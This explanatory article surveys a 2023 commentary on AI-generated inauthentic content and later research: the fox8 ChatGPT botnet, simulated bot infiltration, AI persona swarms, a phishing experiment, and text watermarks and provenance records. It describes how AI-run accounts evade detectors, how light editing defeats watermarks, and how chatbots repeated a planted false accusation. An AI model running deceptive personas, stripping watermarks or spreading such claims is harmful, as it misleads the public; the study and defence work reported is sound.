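# "Addressing the harms of AI-generated inauthentic content": the 2023 commentary by Menczer, Crandall, Ahn and Kapadia

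## What is the commentary, and what problem does it address?

*Addressing the harms of AI-generated inauthentic content* is a two-page commentary by Filippo Menczer, David Crandall, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Apu Kapadia, published in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2023. It covers the harm that people can do with fake content from generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound on request) and what might reduce that harm. It is an opinion piece and reports no experiments or new data. Menczer directs the Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), a research centre at Indiana University. OSoMe's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023) lists the commentary as one of two "opinion articles" on the risks of language models.

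This account relies on works that cite the commentary and on its authors' other writing, so it reports the commentary's topics but does not attribute any particular wording, ranking or reasoning to the four authors. In outline, the threats are deception at scale, impersonation and astroturfing. The remedies are watermarking (hiding a signal in AI output that software can later recognise), provenance records (cryptographically signed information, attached to a file, about how it was made and edited), platform policies and regulation.

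Menczer's observatory, OSoMe, announced the commentary on 12 July 2023. It said that AI lowers the cost of producing false but credible content in bulk, which defeats the already weak moderation on social media platforms. OSoMe treated the size of the problem as an open question, asking "How much of this junk is out there already?", and pointed readers to the commentary for "some research ideas".

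### Inauthentic, false and AI-made

Inauthentic content deceives people about who made it, who is speaking or how many people are behind it, though its claims may be true. Suppose a company opposes a new tax and runs two hundred accounts, each posing as a different shopkeeper and posting the correct tax rate along with a complaint. The posts are accurate about the tax but inauthentic, because readers believe that two hundred shopkeepers are angry. If a real shopkeeper misreads the bill and posts the wrong rate under her own name, her post is false but authentic. A fact-checker can correct her post but would find nothing to correct in the company's.

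AI-generated content is another category. *Moderating Synthetic Content* considers an AI-generated recording of a politician's voice. If the creator labels the recording as AI-generated, listeners may take it for political satire, and it is less likely to mislead anyone. The recording is inauthentic if the creator conceals that it was made with AI. In practice the categories overlap a good deal, and the observatory's own announcement merges two of them in the phrase "false but credible content".

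### What the three threats are

Deception at scale means producing misleading material so cheaply that one operator can match the output of a staff of writers. The tool for this is the large language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. *GenAI Against Humanity* (Ferrara, 2023), a catalogue of possible abuses, describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation. NewsGuard's researchers asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for articles based on false narratives, and it produced them about 80% of the time.

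Producing content in volume also helps an operator evade fact-checkers. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) points out that fact-checkers prioritize claims that circulate widely. An operator can have a model rewrite one claim in many variants, each of which reaches only a few people. No single version then spreads widely enough to attract a fact-check, though together they may reach as many people as a viral post.

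Impersonation, which means posing as a particular person or institution that the target trusts, predates ChatGPT. In Ferrara's opening example, from March 2019, a synthetic voice imitated the head of a German company, and the chief executive of its British subsidiary lost $243,000 to the fraud. Augenstein and colleagues expect that text could also be used for impersonation. Anyone with enough of a journalist's or politician's writing could, in their view, train a model to imitate the style, then spread the results on social media to discredit the supposed writer.

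Astroturfing means faking grassroots support or opposition by making a few actors look like many independent people. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and automated submissions overwhelmed the consultation. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) uses this example to show how language models could create false "majority opinions". Astroturfing works because people take cues from one another. Augenstein and colleagues cite a finding from Menczer's group that social media users are less likely to fact-check a claim, and more likely to share it, when many others appear to have liked or shared it. Coordinated accounts can therefore produce synthetic consensus, the false impression that most people agree.

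In 2023, one website was already selling photographs of people who do not exist for $2.99 each, or $1,000 for a thousand, according to Ferrara, who also describes how a single language model could run hundreds of Twitter accounts for one political agenda. Two years later, Menczer and a larger group of researchers warned about a more advanced form, AI swarms, in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025). These swarms consist of many AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with each other and adapt to how people respond.

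### What other researchers cite it for

The paper by Augenstein and colleagues is probably the best guide to the commentary, since Menczer is one of the paper's eighteen authors and presumably had a say in how it cites his work. The paper came out in October 2023, three months after the commentary, and cites it three times.

One citation supports the statement that language models put individuals at risk through "the generation of inauthentic or misleading content at scale". Another concerns a remedy for fake content, which does its damage by spreading. Platforms or regulators could demand proof of provenance and limit the reach of content before many people have seen it. This is a stronger measure than a label, which leaves readers to decide what to make of a post.

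The last citation comes in the closing recommendations, where Augenstein and colleagues call for better coordination detection, which uses shared patterns of timing, links or reposts to find accounts that act together. They want it to catch suspiciously similar and potentially harmful content from malicious actors who use language models. They cite the commentary for the malicious actors and an earlier study from Menczer's group for the detection method. This passage is not evidence that the commentary itself recommends coordination detection, although Menczer has worked on the method for years.

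Ferrara, who is also among the eighteen authors, cites the commentary twice in his own article's list of safeguards, for authentication protocols that check whether content or a request from an AI system is legitimate, and for disclaimers that tell an audience that an algorithm produced what they are watching or reading. He warns that most of the safeguards on the list would work for "complying actors", people willing to follow rules. Menczer and his co-authors worry mostly about people who are unwilling to follow them.

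### Fifteen years of work on online deception

Menczer's group was studying astroturfing well before language models could write passable prose. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) describes a system for finding political astroturfing on Twitter. The paper distinguishes astroturfing from spam by its purpose, since spammers usually want clicks and astroturfers want "to establish a false sense of group consensus". The researchers called such messages "truthy" and wanted to test whether they share signatures early in their spread, before they go viral. Their system relied mainly on how a message spread, not on its content. This approach is still useful because a language model can improve a post's wording without changing the pattern in which a group of accounts spreads it.

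Much of the later work dealt with social bots, which are social media accounts controlled at least in part by software. Researchers had found them distorting conversations about elections and public health. According to *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023), traditional bots followed fixed instructions to send spam, follow accounts or amplify a message, and generally could not hold a natural conversation or sustain a believable persona. Their operators compensated by exploiting how platforms work. OSoMe lists two such tactics that its researchers documented on Twitter. In "follow trains", users post lists of accounts for others to follow, and daily follower growth rose about six-fold for the accounts these lists promoted most heavily. Other networks repeatedly liked and unliked posts that they later deleted, to mislead the ranking algorithm. The researchers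 found these networks by analysing more than a billion deletions.

Neither trick requires good writing. In 2023, people feared that language models would supply this skill, which bots had always lacked. Yang and Menczer describe an early case, a group of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT.

### The social phishing experiment

The group's work on impersonation began even earlier. Phishing is fraud in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or other sensitive information. In April 2005, Tom Jagatic, Nathaniel Johnson, Markus Jakobsson and Menczer ran a real but harmless phishing attack on students at Indiana University to find out how much using a friend's name improves an attacker's chances of success.

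For *Social Phishing* (2005), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues first crawled social network sites with ordinary web-scripting tools and built a database of tens of thousands of relationships. They matched the names against the university's address book and chose targets aged 18 to 24. Each student in the main group received an email that seemed to come from a friend. According to the security writer Bruce Schneier in *Phishing Studies*, the text consisted of "hey, check this out!" and a link. The link led to a site that asked for the student's university username and password, though its address was plainly not the university's. The researchers checked each password against the university's login service without storing any. A control group received the same message from an invented stranger with a university email address.

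Of the 487 students who received a message that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password. Of the 94 who received one from a stranger, 15 (16%) did. The 95% confidence intervals, 68–76% and 9–23%, are far apart. The gap was wider among science students, where the friend's message deceived 77 of 96 and the stranger's deceived none of 17. The team had also planned a third version with more social context, but a coding error sent students a message that bore someone else's name and listed the recipients as the senders. Of the 260 students who received it, 139 still gave up their passwords.

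The exact numbers call for some caution because all the subjects were students at one university, and the researchers selected them partly for how much they had disclosed about themselves online. The stranger's university address may also have made him more credible, so 16% is perhaps too high for a complete outsider. But these factors fall far short of explaining a four-and-a-half-fold difference.

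The students had not consented in advance, because notice would have spoiled the test, and the university's ethics board approved a waiver. Afterwards the team wrote to all 1,731 participants, including the people whose names it had used, and opened a blog for comments. Some students called the study unethical or illegal, though only 30 participants complained to the campus support centre. In the blog's 440 posts, nobody admitted falling for the message. Jagatic and colleagues concluded that surveys probably underestimate phishing badly, and the same doubt applies to any attempt to measure online deception by asking people whether they were deceived.

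Every student in the 2005 study received the same four-word email, and its success depended almost entirely on the friend's name. This suggests that better-written emails would add little to this type of attack. But language models also make it easy to tailor the message to each target. An attacker can put a target's earlier emails or posts into a prompt, as Augenstein and colleagues note, and get a message that fits a conversation the target is already having, then repeat this for a very large number of people.

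Jagatic and colleagues also proposed digital signatures for email, a defence that resembles one of the remedies in the 2023 commentary. If people routinely signed their email, many students would have noticed that the message did not come from their friend. A provenance record applies the same idea to images, video and text. The researchers did not expect signatures to protect everyone, and cited a user study in which many people remained vulnerable.

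### The summer of 2023

The commentary appeared about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By analysts' estimates, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. The spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter outside their makers' control, got less attention outside the field. People were soon running one such model, Meta's LLaMA, on laptops, and other groups quickly built chatbots on it, including Alpaca and Vicuna. Augenstein and colleagues saw that safety training and watermarks at the large AI companies may do little against someone who has their own model.

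By then, AI-generated misinformation was already the subject of wide public debate. In January, researchers at OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown had warned of "highly scalable" covert influence campaigns, in a paper quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Identify False Twitter Personas Likely Powered by ChatGPT*. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, predicted that ChatGPT would be "the most powerful tool for spreading misinformation" the internet had seen. On 10 July, two days before the observatory's announcement, Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) reported that warnings about AI as a threat to human existence had overshadowed the danger of a rise in misinformation, which many experts considered much closer. It also cited estimates that AI-generated content might soon make up 99% or more of all information on the internet.

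Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan did not fully share this concern. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, they granted that generative AI makes some harms worse but thought other fears overblown. They put the objection more sharply in a summary of the essay, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, writing that for disinformation, generative AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". They argued that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is getting the material in front of people who will believe it, and that cheaper text does not help much with that. The observatory also cited cost in its announcement, so the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests, though they differed over whether cost had been limiting bad actors.

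Hardly any field evidence existed to settle the matter. Yang and Menczer wrote in July 2023 that existing studies consisted mainly of predictions and laboratory experiments, and that evidence of malicious use in the wild was "largely anecdotal". Evidence was also becoming harder to gather. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company closed the data access that much bot research had depended on, and by mid-2023 OSoMe had lost its main source. At the end of the year, its staff were building tools to collect data from TikTok, Bluesky and Mastodon instead.

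## Has generative AI made online deception worse?

### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer found the fox8 botnet because its operator was careless. When a prompt broke OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT refused with a stock reply that often included the phrase "as an AI language model". A program that posts whatever ChatGPT returns will sometimes post these refusals. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

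Most of these accounts probably belonged to people sharing answers from ChatGPT, which was then a novelty. The researchers checked a sample of 100 accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who had posted or retweeted ChatGPT's output. But some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites: fox8.news (unconnected with the real news outlet at fox8.com), cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. All three were registered on 8 and 9 February 2023. They took their articles from outlets such as Forbes and Vox, and used pop-ups to urge visitors to install suspicious software. The researchers selected every account that linked to any of these sites, 1,140 in total.

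Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old, their profiles commonly mentioned cryptocurrency, and many posted selfies that the operator had copied from Instagram and elsewhere. Only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three sites. But the connections between the accounts were unusual. On average, about 14 other fox8 accounts followed each one, and that number varied much less than follower counts normally do. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among the 7,972 other accounts that had posted the phrase.

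That twelvefold gap somewhat overstates the difference. The comparison group is seven times larger, and as a group grows, the number of possible pairs rises much faster than the number of accounts each one replies to. On average, each fox8 bot interacted with two or three other fox8 bots, while each comparison account interacted with slightly more than one other account in its group.

Software that judged accounts or texts one at a time did badly. Botometer, a bot detector from Menczer's observatory that was trained before ChatGPT existed, rated almost all the fox8 accounts as human. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, gave near-zero scores even to the tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself. OpenAI's own classifier did better at first. Averaged over each account's tweets, its scores separated the bots from 1,140 human accounts with an F1 score of 0.84 (F1 combines the share of bots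 caught with the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and 1 is perfect). But when the researchers tried it on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815. They checked the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Short tweets caused some of the errors, since "thank you" and "amen" both scored above the cut-off.

The refusals first pointed to the botnet, and its accounts then gave it away by sharing websites and hashtags and promoting each other. Yang and Menczer argue that coordination detection could use these signals, but they did not run such a detector on fox8, and they warn that one built around this botnet's habits may miss other botnets.

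Searching for accidental refusals can only find operators who let them through. A simple keyword filter would have caught the refusals, and an operator with an open-weight model can remove the training that makes it refuse. Yang and Menczer call the fox8 botnet "likely the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, but one botnet gives no way to estimate how many others exist. The botnet's 1,205 self-revealing tweets are also a biased sample of its content. Of these, 81% were refusals to write harmful or hateful material, but such requests are the most likely to produce a refusal, so the operator's usual prompts may have been much milder.

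### Simulating infiltration

Fox8 is evidence that someone used a language model to run fake accounts. The effect such accounts can have on a community is harder to study, because releasing hundreds of them among real people would be unethical, so Menczer's group built a simulation. In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) started with a network of 10,006 real Twitter accounts from June 2017, each following about 180 of the others. All of them had shared at least ten links to news sources, including at least one low-quality source. The researchers then added about 500 inauthentic accounts, or 5% of the real total.

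At each step, one account either posts a new message or reshares one of the 15 most recent messages in its feed, with equal probability. The message then appears in its followers' feeds. Every message has a quality and an appeal, both between 0 and 1. The probability that a user who reshares something will pick message m is

P(m) = aₘeₘrₘ / Σⱼ aⱼeⱼrⱼ

where a is the message's appeal, e is the number of times the accounts this user follows have shared it, r is its recency, and the sum runs over every message in the feed. Quality does not appear in the formula. Good information circulates in the model only because real accounts mostly post good information, while the inauthentic accounts post messages of quality zero. The simulation runs until the average quality in real users' feeds settles, and the researchers compare that figure with a run that has no inauthentic accounts.

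They varied three tactics. Infiltration is the probability that a given real user follows a given inauthentic account. Flooding means sharing each message many times to make it look more popular, and deception means giving messages the highest possible appeal.

| Tactic | Setting | Quality left, compared with no manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 10% chance of following each inauthentic account | less than half |
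| Flooding | each message shared 64 times, 1% infiltration | less than 70% |
| Deception | every message at maximum appeal, 1% infiltration | about 70% |
| Infiltration with flooding or with deception | settings above, 10% infiltration | 40% |
| All three | settings above, 10% infiltration | 30% |

Infiltration did the most damage. Gaining followers at random also did more harm than targeting influential accounts, because low-quality posts aimed at a few popular users pile up in their feeds and displace one another.

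The 10% setting puts more fake accounts in feeds than the figure suggests. With 500 inauthentic accounts, the average user follows about 50 of them alongside 180 real ones, so more than a fifth of the accounts in a typical feed are fake. The model assumes this level of infiltration and shows how much harm follows, but it doesn't address how hard that level would be to reach. It also omits posts that a platform recommends from accounts the user does not follow, which make up a growing part of many real feeds. The researchers measured the quality of what users see but did not model whether anyone's opinion changes.

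The simulation doesn't include a language model either. It is relevant to generative AI because fake accounts win followers largely through believable conversation, which older bots could not manage. In Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), Menczer gives the example of agents that discuss the latest game with a sports fan and current events with a news junkie until both follow them back.

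### Swarms and synthetic consensus

Schroeder and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Menczer, developed this into a general warning in the journal *Science* in January 2026. They begin with Russia's Internet Research Agency, which used human staff to run fake Twitter accounts in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers later found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues treat this as an example of the limits of operations that rely on human labour, which is expensive and slow to adjust.

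AI swarms would loosen those limits. One operator could run thousands of personas, map a social network to find receptive communities, and join them by writing the way their members do. Varied wording and irregular posting times would get past detectors that look for accounts behaving alike. The swarm could also test a very large number of messages, keep whatever draws a response, and stay in a community for years.

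Schroeder and colleagues expect much of the harm to come from synthetic consensus, because they think people are often swayed more by what their peers seem to believe than by evidence. They connect this to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the combined judgment of many people can beat an expert's. The effect depends on people judging independently. If one operator runs a hundred accounts, a reader who takes them for separate people counts one opinion a hundred times. Menczer points out in Stuff that debunking does not help much with this, because the impression that everyone agrees can outlast any particular claim.

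The article lists other possible harms, such as mass harassment of journalists and politicians by accounts that appear to act spontaneously, and large amounts of fabricated text ending up in the training data of later AI models. People may also start to suspect that real users are bots. Schroeder and colleagues call all of these "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank, moderate and pay for content.

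Menczer went a little further a month later, writing in Stuff that "our evidence suggests these tactics are already being deployed". The case he describes, fox8, falls well short of a swarm. Yang and Menczer thought its accounts followed preset rules about when and how to act, and used ChatGPT only to write posts and replies.

### The case that the fears are overblown

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier answered the warnings about quantity, quality and personalization in turn. On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and that a larger supply doesn't give people more time to read it. False stories were already free and plentiful before ChatGPT, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small, very active group consumed most of them. Its members had the same access as everyone else but were strongly partisan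 or distrusted institutions.

The three authors also expected better fakes to change little. Photoshop had long allowed people to make convincing images, and AI can improve reliable journalism too. People see so much more reliable content than misinformation that, for misinformation to overtake it, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content. On personalization, they noted that studies of targeted political messages had found small effects that depended heavily on context, and that a text generator does not supply the data or advertising systems needed for targeting. They relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies and did not rule out worse effects elsewhere.

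Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that distribution is the hard part of online deception. Their example is an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market in 2023. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and they note that an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. The hoax spread because the account behind it had a blue check mark that made it look like a news organization, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers retweeted it.

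Kapoor and Narayanan make an exception for harms that don't depend on a large audience, and they largely agree with those who warn about impersonation. A cloned voice only has to fool the person who answers the phone. In one voice-cloning scam, an elderly couple paid 21,000 Canadian dollars because they believed their son needed it for legal fees. Fake sexual images hurt their victims even if few people see them.

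Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) concluded that the large effects many had predicted for the 2024 elections "did not happen", and that traditional influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more. They argue partly that voters are hard to persuade by any means, citing a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political advertisements from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout, polarization or views of the candidates. If professional campaigns with billions of dollars barely change votes, a cheap botnet seems unlikely to do better.

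This is strong evidence about advertising, but it bears less directly on infiltration, where the messages come from what looks like a circle of acquaintances and may continue for months. In a footnote to their 2023 article, Simon, Altay and Mercier raise the possibility that chatbots posing as people could form relationships at scale and then feed misinformation to their new friends, but they set it aside as "entirely speculative". Schroeder and colleagues have a very similar worry. The advertising experiments do not refute it, though Schroeder and colleagues have no field experiment of their own to support it.

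Both camps cite the same Russian campaign, which had no measurable effect. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a sign that people exaggerate the power of online disinformation, while Schroeder and colleagues attribute it to the limits of human staff. The result fits both explanations. Testing them would require measuring an audience's beliefs before and after an AI-run campaign that overcame those limits.

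### Use, reach and belief

Online deception could be called worse if more operators used AI to deceive, more people saw the results, or more people changed their minds because of them. The field evidence is good on the first, patchy on the second and almost absent on the third.

Menczer's reading of fox8 conflicts with the sceptics' view of reach. Platforms promote posts that attract replies and retweets, so accounts can get their posts promoted by chatting with each other, and a language model makes the chatter look natural. Cheaply produced content would then also reach more people. In his Stuff article, Menczer writes that fox8 tricked X's recommendation algorithm in this way and gained "significant numbers of followers".

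The mechanism is credible, but the 2023 study did not measure how often Twitter recommended the posts. The accounts had an average of 74 followers each. About 14 of those were other fox8 bots, and some of the remaining 60 or so may also have been fake. Fox8 might have reached more people through recommendations than through followers, but nobody has published the data needed to check.

Campaigns could reach many people without generative AI. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, used Meta's internal data on 49 networks of deceptive accounts that the company had caught. The networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, about 15% of its active adult users in the country. Three networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached. One of the three belonged to a marketing firm, Rally Forge, whose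 workers wrote thousands of posts under invented American identities. A language model could now write such posts for very little money. But most of the 49 networks reached few people, and the successful ones depended on ordinary users resharing their posts, much as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect.

Content that reaches that many people can still be a small part of what each person sees. Among study participants who saw any of it in the six weeks before the election, it made up on average 0.3% of the political material they viewed on Facebook. For participants at the 99th percentile, it made up 3%.

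The best recent measurement of reach concerns Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that plants invented stories. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who co-wrote a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, described the campaign in an interview titled *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The campaign places a story online and uses social media influencers to introduce it to communities inclined to believe it. If this works, real people then repeat the story without knowing where it came from.

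The researchers tracked 11 stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, such as a claim that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could measure that story's spread by counting posts on X that contained both words. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted on average for about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy. This count presumably includes posts mocking or debunking the story, and it covers the whole campaign, so it cannot isolate any contribution from AI. Influencers spread the stories, which again fits the sceptics' view that the difficulty lies in distribution.

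In Linvill's reading of the result, the campaign aims to change what people talk about. He thinks this can matter even if nobody is persuaded, because policymakers may take the conversation as a sign of what the public believes. Experiments that measure votes or attitudes would not detect this effect.

Storm-1516 appeared again in the 2026 US midterm elections. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt describes the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video was probably AI-generated, and the network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

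By the next morning, according to NewsGuard, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation when asked about it. Brandt explains that chatbots are most prone to this in the first hours after a claim appears, when no reliable source has yet addressed it. The sceptics of 2023 had treated generative AI as a tool for making content and argued that it did not lower the cost of distributing that content. In the Talarico case, AI products distributed the claim themselves, at no cost to the operator, and presented it as an answer instead of a stranger's post. Brandt doubts that Storm-1516 planned this, and NewsGuard's test did not measure how many voters asked the chatbots about the claim.

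Neither the view count nor the chatbot answers show whether anyone believed the accusation. The closest thing to evidence on belief comes from laboratory experiments, in which language models have shifted even deep-seated beliefs, as Schroeder and colleagues note. But participants in an experiment have already agreed to give their attention, while an operator on social media must first compete for it with everything else in the feed.

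## Can watermarks and provenance records identify AI-generated content?

Software that looks for signs of AI authorship in finished text failed on fox8, and similar tools for images are becoming less accurate. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) tested twenty detectors on ten image generators released since late 2022. The best detector available at the time was right 99.5% of the time on the 2022 generators and 76% of the time on those from 2026, compared with 50% for guessing.

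Watermarks and provenance records rely less on guesswork because whoever makes the content supplies evidence of its origin. Their main weakness is that they require the maker's cooperation.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and uses those probabilities to draw the next token at random. Often several tokens would do equally well, and a watermark works by influencing the choice among them.

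*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) presented an influential early scheme six months before the commentary. Before the model picks each token, the software feeds the previous token into a secret formula, which determines a new random split of the vocabulary. A share g of the tokens become favoured, and the software adds a fixed bonus to their scores. The model then draws its next token as usual. If "lovely" and "pleasant" were equally likely and only "lovely" is favoured, the model will now usually write "lovely".

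The bonus has little effect when one token is far more likely than the rest. After "Barack", for example, the model will almost always write "Obama" even if other tokens get the bonus. A simpler version in the same paper banned the tokens that get no bonus, which made the watermark very easy to detect but would sometimes have stopped the model from writing "Obama".

The detector needs the secret formula but not the model. It recreates the split at each position and counts how many tokens in the text were favoured. A person who doesn't know the formula will hit favoured tokens about a share g of the time, so the test measures how far the count exceeds that:

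z = (favoured count − gT) / √(T g(1 − g))

T is the number of tokens, and z is the excess in standard deviations. Suppose g is 0.5 and a text of 200 tokens contains 140 favoured ones. An unmarked text would contain about 100 by chance, so z is 40/√50, or about 5.7. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts of that length would score that high. A post of 20 tokens with 14 favoured ones has the same proportion, 70%, but its z is only 4/√5, or about 1.8, and about 6% of unmarked posts of that length would score at least that high by chance.

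Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, which wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. A text with 70% favoured tokens must be 100 tokens long to reach that threshold, which is roughly 75 English words and more than fit in a 280-character post.

Lowering the threshold would catch more short AI-generated posts, but it would also wrongly flag too many human-written ones for a large platform to accept. If people write 100 million posts a day without AI, a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 would wrongly flag 3,000 of them each day, and a rate of 1% would flag a million. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024 for withholding a text watermark it had already built.

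Anyone investigating an account, such as a platform, could partly get round this by testing together posts that are too short to test alone, provided that most of them came from the same watermarked model. Ten posts of 20 tokens, each with 14 favoured, add up to 140 favoured tokens out of 200, and z is again 5.7.

### How well text watermarks perform

In their own test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token passages at the strict threshold. A small model generated the passages as continuations of news-like articles, with a fairly strong bonus. Most of the passages they missed were predictable, typically text the model had memorised.

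Commercial watermarks generally have to affect the text less, because customers will not accept worse writing. SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, draws several candidate tokens from the model's unaltered probabilities. It gives each candidate a number derived from a secret key, then chooses among them through a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins. In its standard setting, this leaves the overall probabilities of any single response unchanged. The detector checks whether a text's tokens have unusually high numbers.

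Outsiders can't test the watermark in Gemini itself, so Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran Google's public version of the method on two open-weight models in *Watermarks Without Verification*. At a 1% false-positive rate, they detected the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56–59% of 400-token ones. On computer code, detection was barely better than chance. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because there were so few plausible next tokens to choose from.

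The watermark had little effect on output quality. It changed prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. Watermarked code from one of the two models passed its tests about 3 percentage points less often, and code from the other showed no measurable loss.

The 39% figure can't be compared directly with the 98.4% from 2023 because the two tests used different models and text. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple detector, and the trained one in Google's public software may do better. Still, some of the gap probably comes from leaving the model's probabilities unchanged.

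OpenAI reports better results for textGrain, the text watermark it announced in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's detector found about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on psychology, again at a target of 1% false positives, but did substantially worse on mathematics. Detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. This is more worrying for anyone hoping to catch deliberate deception, since changing that many words is not much work. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

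There is also a mathematical reason to expect textGrain to be fragile. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) calculated how much of a watermark must survive editing for any detector to find it. For a 10,000-token text in which the model was 90% sure of each token, their formulas imply that the basic version of textGrain needs the signal to survive at roughly 10% of positions, while an older method called Gumbel-max needs only about 3%. These percentages are rough because the theory describes how the limits change with length and leaves out constants. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain is not, so a better design may be possible.

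Images, video and audio are easier to watermark than text because they contain far more detail to hide a signal in. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google designed SynthID's image watermark to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots.

### What a provenance record proves

The main standard for provenance records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose backers include news organisations, AI developers and social media platforms. When a press photographer takes a picture, a camera that supports the standard writes a statement of when and on what device it was taken, computes a digital fingerprint of the image, and signs both with a secret key. If an editor later crops the picture, the editing software adds its own signed entry. A reader's software can check the signatures with the signers' public keys. It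 can also detect a change made without a signed entry, because the image no longer matches the signed fingerprint. For an AI-generated image, the AI company signs instead, and the statement names its tool as the source.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key made this statement about this file, and that nobody has altered either since. The signed statement may still be false, so the reader has to decide whether to trust the signer. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) slightly overstates what the standard can do when it says that it can assure people that the signed information is accurate.

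A record of origin and edits also doesn't prove that a picture shows what its caption claims. A record with the original date would expose an old photograph passed off as new, but not a staged scene or a genuine new photograph with a misleading caption.

A missing provenance record shows very little at present. The camera may not support the standard, or ordinary processing or sharing may have removed the record along with the file's other metadata. Someone may also have removed it on purpose. Susser and colleagues point out that a platform could discourage deliberate removal only by treating every file without a record as suspect. That would be fair only if nearly all honest content carried one.

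A provenance record's signature should become invalid when someone changes the file, while a watermark should survive the change. Using both makes sense because the record holds details that a watermark usually can't, and the watermark may remain when the record is gone. But the two can contradict each other after edits, as Nemecek and colleagues note.

### Marking the fake or certifying the real

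Marking AI output requires cooperation from the makers of the generators, and some users will choose a generator because it leaves no mark. A propagandist, for example, has no reason to mark his forgeries, and anyone can run an open-weight model without a watermark. Certifying authentic material instead requires cooperation from people who want to be believed, such as news agencies, which have good reason to sign their photographs.

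Certification could make people distrust genuine content that lacks it. If the public learned to expect a signature, it might dismiss a witness's footage of an attack because it was filmed on an old phone that couldn't add one.

Augenstein and colleagues suggested in 2023 that signatures could also prove that text is not AI-generated. This seems much harder than for photographs, because a camera can sign what its sensor recorded, while a signature on an essay shows only who vouches for it, not how it was written. Such a signature can still help against impersonation, as with the emails in the 2005 phishing experiment.

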